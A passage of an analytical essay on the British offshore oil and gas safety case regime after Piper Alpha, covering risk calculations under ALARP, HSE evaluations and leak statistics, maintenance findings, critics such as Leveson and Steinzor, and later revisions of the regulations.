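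A numerical limit also gives companies an incentive to manipulate the calculation. HSE's *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)*, later guidance for inspectors, warns about companies that multiplied the yearly failure rate by the fraction of the year when people were on board. If a refuge would fail once in 200 years and a crew is present for a tenth of the time, the multiplication gives once in 2,000 years. That appears well within the 1992 benchmark, but the failure rate while the crew is on board is still five times the benchmark.

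### Putting a number on risk

A QRA of a whole platform lists the possible major accidents and estimates how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. Multiplying each accident's yearly frequency by its expected deaths, and adding up the results, gives the potential loss of life (PLL), the expected number of deaths a year. These figures are invented:

| Accident | Frequency | Expected deaths | Contribution to PLL |
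|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in the processing area | 1 in 100 a year | 1 | 0.01 |
| Helicopter crash | 1 in 500 a year | 10 | 0.02 |
| Burst gas riser | 1 in 1,000 a year | 50 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.08 |

A PLL of 0.08 means one death every twelve and a half years on average. But more than half of the total comes from an accident that would probably never happen during the platform's life, so a good safety record is weak evidence about that risk.

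Now suppose that the operator could spend £3 million on a measure that would reduce the expected deaths from a burst riser from 50 to 20. The yearly frequency of a burst is 1 in 1,000, so averting 30 deaths per burst would avert 0.03 deaths a year on average. If the platform has 20 years left, the measure would avert 0.6 deaths in total, at a cost per death averted of £3 million divided by 0.6, or £5 million.

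If the operator also values preventing a death at £1 million, the measure costs five times what it is worth, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. The legal test of gross disproportion is stricter, but the *Edwards* judgment set no ratio, so an operator who refuses the measure has to show that five to one is grossly disproportionate. HSE did not plan to set general criteria and expected each company to develop and explain its own.

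The platform's remaining life matters a great deal. With only five years left, the same measure would avert 0.15 deaths, at a cost of £20 million per death averted. Pape accepted that ALARP could justify different standards on different installations for such reasons. He also concluded that new platforms should have state-of-the-art safety features, because changes are far easier at the design stage.

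### Doubts about the numbers

The answer is only as reliable as the estimated frequencies. If the riser would burst once in 300 years, the measure costs £1.5 million per death averted and would be very hard to refuse. At once in 3,000 years, it costs £15 million per death averted, and the operator has a reasonable case for doing nothing. Estimates for rare accidents can be wrong by a factor of ten. Companies often had to use failure rates averaged across the industry, which might not fit their own equipment or maintenance.

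Wendes lists several things BP felt unable to calculate rigorously in 1992, including the movement of smoke into the refuge, the loss of command and human factors. These were among the main reasons so many men died on Piper Alpha. He also warned that risk figures "look very imposing, comprehensive and authoritative", so people quickly forget the assumptions behind them. Some managers in HSE's 1995 survey were also sceptical about relying on PLL. Companies often left QRA to outside contractors, which is a serious weakness because the main purpose of the process is for the company to understand its own risks.

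HSE agreed with much of this. Barrell said that companies should never use QRA mechanically or as a substitute for engineering judgement, and that its value lay in comparing options and finding the areas of highest risk. Pape wanted operators to state their assumptions and err on the side of pessimism. He conceded that rare but major violations of rules might not show up in average failure data, and suggested using QRA to test whether a platform could withstand one. He also pointed out that oil companies already relied on very uncertain forecasts when they bid for exploration rights, where the winning offer was often double the next highest. The comparison is fair on uncertainty, but a company that overbids loses only its own money, while one that underestimates the risks on a platform can endanger its workers.

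HSE's position was less consistent than its general advice suggests. According to Wendes, the draft guidance discussed the limits of QRA sensibly but then set specific standards for the refuge that all but forced BP to carry out a full QRA. BP decided it needed four consultancies working in parallel to meet the deadlines. Judgements about whether a risk fell above or below a threshold replaced comparisons of options, in which errors matter less.

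Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, describes how regulation later came to rely on good practice. An operator adopts the precautions already standard in the industry, or shows that its own are at least as good. Calculation then matters mainly where no standard exists. Relying on good practice makes ALARP much easier to enforce, because an inspector can compare a platform with others instead of disputing an estimate of how often accidents will happen. It also makes goal-based regulation more like prescriptive regulation, and it depends on the industry's usual practice being good enough.

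### What preparing a case could reveal

The best argument for the exercise is that it sometimes led to changes that no general rule would have required. Wilkinson gives two examples in his 2002 paper: moving the accommodation to a separate structure 70 metres away, and a £6 million change to pipework. Separate accommodation avoids the dangerous layout of Piper Alpha, but requiring it everywhere would make little sense because many installations are too small to justify a second structure.

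HSE's questions prompted further changes, costing from about £10,000 to £8 million. One rig owner could not show that people could reach the rear lifeboats during a fire, and agreed to add heat protection to the routes. The operator of a floating production platform replaced six mooring lines after HSE asked about a catastrophic failure of the moorings. Questions about the upper boundary for ALARP brought forward safety improvements on one fixed platform by up to a year. Another rig owner did not show that the risks were tolerable or commit to upgrading the rig. It withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing the rig in the UK, so the requirement for acceptance removed a doubtful installation without a formal refusal.

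Any competent inspection could have found some of these problems. HSE raised two of its examples, for instance, because a rig's mud and gas separator did not meet existing UK standards.

### The supporting regulations

Cullen and HSE intended the safety case to work alongside other law. Barrell planned goal-setting regulations to establish basic standards for every installation, with the safety case showing how each operator met them. Two sets followed in 1995, one on fire, explosion and emergency response (known as PFEER) and the other on management and administration. A third, in 1996, covered design and construction, and replaced certificates of fitness with independent verification that the installation was sound. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* describes the duties in these regulations as broad and largely unquantified,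 which leaves operators freer to develop their own solutions.

Some managers nevertheless feared a return to prescription, mostly because of PFEER and its code of practice. One thought the new regulations would dilute the power of the safety case. European law also pushed towards prescription. The *Explanatory Note* to the 1996 regulations links their schedule of additional requirements to a 1992 directive on minimum standards for workers in the oil, gas and other extractive industries. HSE's guide to the regulations lists a separate regulation on helicopter landing areas.

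The clearest remaining example of the older approach was the requirement for emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, which the Department of Energy had introduced in 1989. Such a valve is useful wherever there is a gas riser, just as a second shaft is useful in any mine. Operators did not have to work out from first principles whether to install one, but they still had to consider in their safety cases whether it would survive the first explosion.

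## Whether the regime made offshore work safer

HSE first tried to measure the effect of the Regulations in 1995, before it had finished assessing the first round of safety cases. Disasters like Piper Alpha are too rare for two years without one to show whether the Regulations were working, so HSE relied on companies' risk estimates, their spending, and the opinions of managers and workers. There were five studies. HSE carried out two itself and commissioned the other three from a research company at Aberdeen University, which chose the firms to survey and did not tell HSE who they were.

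### The 1995 evaluation

Thirteen safety cases gave figures for risk before and after planned improvements. Their combined potential loss of life (PLL), the expected number of deaths a year, fell from 4 to 1.19, or by about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the fall, and their operators were already modifying them heavily, partly for commercial reasons.

These figures were the companies' own predictions, and many of the improvements did not yet exist. HSE calculated each PLL by multiplying the yearly risk to one worker by the size of the workforce, which it took as twice the number on board because a second crew was always ashore. One 1978 platform had 155 people on board and an estimated individual risk of 3.9 in 1,000, so its PLL was 310 × 0.0039, or 1.2 deaths a year. The planned work would reduce this to about 0.26.

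The absolute numbers are open to doubt. Even after the improvements, the estimates implied about 12 deaths a decade for the 13 installations, which had only about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce. According to the trade publication Oil and Gas Advancement, HSE recorded eight deaths in the whole industry in the ten years to 2014/15. The comparison is not exact, because the estimates included transport accidents and rare disasters. HSE argued that errors would tend to cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but this is true only if they affect both figures equally.

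HSE also could not tell how much of the improvement was due to the Regulations. Nine of the 21 companies in the management survey said the Regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other 12 named the Cullen Report as the main influence. Because the Regulations put Cullen's recommendations into law and companies began acting on those recommendations early, no survey could cleanly separate the effects of the two. The shock of the disaster would probably have led to some changes without either.

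The researchers estimated that complying with the Regulations had cost £1.19 billion to £1.36 billion by the end of 1995, about half of what the industry had spent on safety in response to Piper Alpha and Cullen. HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years. Only £1.1 billion of that came from a lower risk of catastrophe, which was less than the lowest cost forecast of £1.55 billion. The economic case therefore depended on better management also preventing many ordinary accidents. By 1995, companies could identify little financial benefit.

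In a sample of safety cases, about 10 per cent of HSE's written queries, called Issue Notes, led to tangible safety improvements, and the rest produced clarification or extra information. HSE replied that companies prepared better cases because they knew someone would examine them. That is plausible, but HSE admitted it could not easily measure the effect.

Of the 1,102 workers who returned questionnaires, most of which were handed out at heliports, 72 per cent said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. Only eight felt less confident. But almost a quarter of the sample thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, so some of those who felt more confident may have misunderstood how the regime worked.

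### Leaks and deaths

Leaks of oil and gas are a better guide to the risk of disaster than ordinary injuries, because a serious leak can lead directly to a fire or explosion. The European Commission once estimated that the British regime had halved the risk of major accidents, basing this on a halving of injury and death rates. Hopkins (2013), in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, calls that inference unjustified, since companies have often had very low injury rates just before a disaster. He gives more weight to the fall in serious leaks.

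HSE grades each release as minor, significant or major. Its published series begins in October 1992, months before the Regulations took effect, so it has almost no earlier data for comparison. The first five rows below come from Wired-Gov's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2*, and the last is the sum of the quarterly figures in HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026).

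| Year | Major | Significant | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997/98 | 13 | 139 | 66 |
| 1998/99 | 15 | 134 | 85 |
| 1999/2000 | 12 | 127 | 95 |
| 2000/01 | 8 | 117 | 145 |
| 2001/02 | 4 | 109 | 128 |
| 2025 | 0 | 19 | 48 |

Major and significant releases together fell from 152 in 1997/98 to 113 in 2001/02 and 19 in 2025. Reports of minor leaks nearly doubled in the first four years, perhaps because companies became better at reporting them.

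Progress in reducing hydrocarbon releases was uneven. HSE aimed to cut serious releases from 113 to 60 by 2007/08, but its *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* describes an increase in the later years of that period. In 2018 HSE warned that some releases had come "perilously close to disaster", according to the BBC's *Offshore oil and gas leaks up by almost a quarter*. Major releases then fell from six in 2018 to three in 2019. *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025), by the trade body Offshore Energies UK, reports none from 2020 to 2024, and there were none in 2025 either. HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report* (2026) lists one major release in the first quarter of 2026.

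The long fall in leaks is probably real, but its size is uncertain. HSE has not validated the latest figures, the reporting rules changed in 2014–15, and the North Sea produces far less oil and gas than it did around 2000. The size of a leak also does not determine how much harm it causes. The largest gas release of 2019, 26,500 kg from the Lancelot platform, caused no disaster, although it was nearly 900 times the size of the estimated first leak on Piper Alpha.

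Offshore deaths are now too few to show much about whether the regime improved safety. There was one in 2014/15 and none in 2024. The official count also excludes deaths in helicopter crashes. A crash in April 2009 killed 16 people, twice as many as HSE recorded in the whole decade.

No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since 1988, but this is only limited evidence that the regime made offshore work safer. If such disasters had continued at an average rate of one every 25 years, which roughly fits the British record up to 1988, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of none in the 33 years since 1993.

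### Key Programme 3

The best evidence against complacency comes from Key Programme 3, in which HSE's own inspectors examined maintenance on about 100 installations between 2004 and 2007. All of them needed accepted safety cases to operate. Paterson reports that maintenance varied widely, even between platforms run by the same company, and that some companies had trouble tracking which equipment was defective or overdue for attention. The main structures and the pipes and vessels that held oil and gas were in reasonably good order, but other pipework and valves were deteriorating.

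*Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) highlights worse findings. Inspectors rated the plant's physical condition as poor at more than half of the installations. When they tested the ventilation systems that should seal the temporary refuge against smoke and gas, 64 per cent of the tests revealed some failure. Smoke killed most of the Piper Alpha victims, and a calculation that a refuge will survive for an hour is unreliable if its dampers don't close.

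Some companies had also written performance standards too vague to test, or had used the same standard on platforms with different equipment. HSE traced the decline partly to the low oil prices of the 1990s, when companies cut staff and maintenance. Paterson adds that engineers had lost influence within the companies and that managers did not fully understand the risk of operating with degraded safety equipment.

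Paterson concludes that the approach was sound but badly implemented, and that a regulator has to look for the risks a company is overlooking. HSE did find these problems, which supports him. But it had accepted the safety cases years earlier, and the operators' own audits should have found the problems first. Key Programme 3 is therefore strong evidence that accepting a safety case does not keep a platform in good condition. It is much weaker evidence that a different type of law would have done so, because detailed rules on valves also depend on someone checking the valves.

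Maintenance is still a problem. The training company Astutis reports that HSE rated 30 per cent of the topics it inspected offshore in 2024 as poor or worse. Inspectors concentrate on areas of concern, so this figure does not describe the average platform. In December 2025 HSE was still finding serious failings in how companies isolate equipment before working on it, according to its *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025). Poor isolation of a pump probably started the Piper Alpha fire.

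### The missing comparison

In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. Many experts then urged the United States to adopt safety cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised the presidential commission on the spill, opposed the idea. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised them on an engineers' mailing list in 2014.

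Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports their conclusion, and that the officials who review their argument have the same bias. She also doubts that any regulator can master every kind of argument a company might make. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as installations, while the United States had about 60 for 3,500. Above all, she complains that supporters have not compared safety cases scientifically with other systems. Civil aviation relies on prescriptive rules and has one of the best safety records of any industry.

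Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore regime at HSE in the 1990s, wrote a reply. He objects most strongly to Leveson's statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". She gave no source, and he says the published North Sea data do not support it. He relies on a competent regulator to challenge a company's bias, and points out that proving something safe is just as hard under prescriptive rules. He also rejects her comparison with American nuclear submarines, which have an excellent record without safety cases. One navy runs a few similar types of submarine, while many companies run offshore installations that differ greatly. The same objection applies, less strongly, to airliners, because manufacturers build many copies of each design and a rule learned from one accident can protect all of them.

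Wilkinson nevertheless agrees that there are few rigorous studies. He cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra for HSE. The review found good support for the claim that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards, but mixed views on safety culture and on whether the benefits justified the cost. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) still found little empirical evidence on the benefits of safety cases.

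International comparisons are inconclusive. OE Digital's *Safety case may be in store for US* reports that William Reilly, co-chair of the presidential commission, claimed the death rate in the Gulf of Mexico was five times that in the North Sea. From 2007 to 2009 Norway, which has a similar regime to Britain's, had a lower death rate and less frequent loss of well control than the United States, but about twice as many reported injuries. Steinzor cites drilling contractors' figures for 2009 that show a smaller gap than Reilly's, with 72 injuries needing medical treatment in American waters and 48 in European waters for about the same number of hours worked. These countries also differ in workforce, equipment and reporting habits.

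### Secrecy and tolerated risk

Steinzor, an American law professor, also objects that the public cannot read a safety case. Only the company, its consultants, the regulator and, in limited circumstances, workers' representatives can see the whole document. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it is specific to the platform or whether HSE was right to accept it. Paterson's reply in the same journal does not answer this point. Companies may have good reasons to keep some technical details private, but that hardly justifies withholding everything.

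Her second objection is that the system tolerates too much risk. HSE's guidance treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year as the most that a worker should face, which is about 3 per cent over a 30-year career. Steinzor also says that the system does not require companies to spend more than £1 million to save a life, although she gives a figure six times higher elsewhere in the article.

The criticism of the 1 in 1,000 limit is fair but incomplete, because the limit was a ceiling and the ALARP duty still applied below it. Eight deaths in ten years among roughly 34,000 workers is a rate about 40 times lower than the limit, though it leaves out helicopter crashes and the chance of another disaster. The £1 million was HSE's value for preventing a death, and the test of gross disproportion could require a company to spend more. Hopkins prefers to avoid such calculations. He argues that companies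 cause disasters through negligence, and that citizens are entitled to protection from it whatever the cost. He agrees with Steinzor more on principle than on policy, because he supports safety cases.

Steinzor also asks why BP, which had years of experience with safety cases in the North Sea, did so badly in the Gulf of Mexico. In the 1995 evaluation, 15 of the 16 oil companies surveyed said the Regulations had improved their operations overseas, which makes her question harder for the regime's supporters to answer. Paterson responds by asking what would replace the safety case. He thinks no regulator could write detailed rules for so complex an industry. Steinzor would require the best available safety technology, publish the compliance documents and rely more on civil and criminal liability. Britain could publish the documents and rely more on liability without abolishing safety cases.

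### The workers' part

Charles Woolfson, John Foster and Matthias Beck argued in *Paying for the Piper* (1997) that the reforms left oil companies with power over safety and trade unions with little influence. Under regulations made in 1989, offshore workers elect their own safety representatives, whereas in unionised workplaces on land the union appoints them. An elected representative has union support only if the workforce is organised, and that support matters to a contractor's employee who fears losing the next job.

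The law did require companies to consult these representatives about the safety case, but in the 1995 survey 19 per cent of them seemed not to know this. About a third felt inadequately informed about the case, and few regularly used any right beyond the right to read it. Managers admitted that they struggled to turn a complex technical document into something useful to the people doing the work.

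Since 2005 the safety case has had to summarise how the company consulted workers' representatives, including when it revises or reviews the case. HSE can check this summary, but a company can describe a consultation accurately without having changed anything as a result. The duty therefore addresses the complaint that workers were left out of the process better than the complaint about power.

### When the case becomes paperwork

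On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, traces the danger to design flaws about 30 years old. Contractors had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before the fire, and it should have identified the danger.

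Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as form-filling and left many of the listed hazards unresolved. This is the bias Leveson describes. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she cites the review's phrase for the result, a "culture of paper safety".

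Wilkinson thinks Leveson relies too heavily on the Nimrod, a single badly flawed example. Military aircraft had no independent regulator comparable to HSE, so the Nimrod is a poor test of the offshore system as a whole. It is a better test of Cullen's hope that a company would write a safety case mainly to assure itself. Offshore cases can mislead too, and only someone who visits the platform can tell whether they do. Wilkinson's 2002 paper described poor installations whose cases made them look better than they were, and well-run ones whose cases did not do them justice.

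### The revisions of 2005 and 2015

By 2004 HSE thought that making companies resubmit their safety cases every three years created a lot of paperwork for diminishing benefit. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005, in force from April 2006, replaced resubmission with a thorough review by the operator at least every five years, unless HSE directed otherwise. Material changes to a safety case still needed HSE's acceptance. Under new guidance, companies were expected to match the depth of a risk assessment to the problem and to put managers rather than consultants in charge of it.

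Steinzor regards the longer interval as a relaxation of the rules. It does mean that HSE must make fresh decisions less often, but inspectors who spend less time reading resubmitted documents can spend more time offshore. Much of Key Programme 3 took place while the three-year cycle still applied, and its findings suggest that frequent resubmission had not kept equipment in good repair.

Deepwater Horizon led to the next revision. The British government quickly concluded that its own regime was fit for purpose. A Commons committee agreed that it was better than the American one, but worried that the industry was still responding to disasters instead of planning for unlikely ones. The European Union adopted a directive in 2013, which Britain implemented through new safety case regulations in 2015.

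The 2015 Regulations extended the safety case to the environmental consequences of major accidents. Companies also had to write a corporate policy for preventing major accidents and identify the equipment critical to protecting the environment as well as people. HSE now regulates jointly with the government's offshore environmental regulator. The 2015 Regulations remained in force after Britain left the EU and still govern most offshore installations, while the 2005 Regulations continue to apply in internal waters such as estuaries. Operators must still have their safety cases accepted and review them every five years.

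### The dispute over ALARP in nuclear regulation

Steinzor thinks the British test lets companies spend too little on safety, but the main complaint in the nuclear industry is now that it makes them spend too much. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier that year under the economist John Fingleton, reported that regulators and companies had become too averse to risk and applied the ALARP test in ways that added cost and delay out of proportion to the benefit. The government accepted its recommendations in principle.

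The legal test already takes cost into account, so the dispute is mostly about how people apply it. Companies have good reason to give way to the regulator because they bear the burden of proof and no fixed ratio defines gross disproportion. If arguing would delay a power station by a month at a cost of £20 million, it is cheaper to accept a £10 million modification that does almost nothing for safety, even if neither side believes it is worthwhile.

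Clearer guidance on when a risk is already low enough would help with this, but it carries a danger because it depends on uncertain estimates of rare accidents. An underestimated risk may stay hidden for decades, unlike overspending on a reactor, which shows up in its budget.
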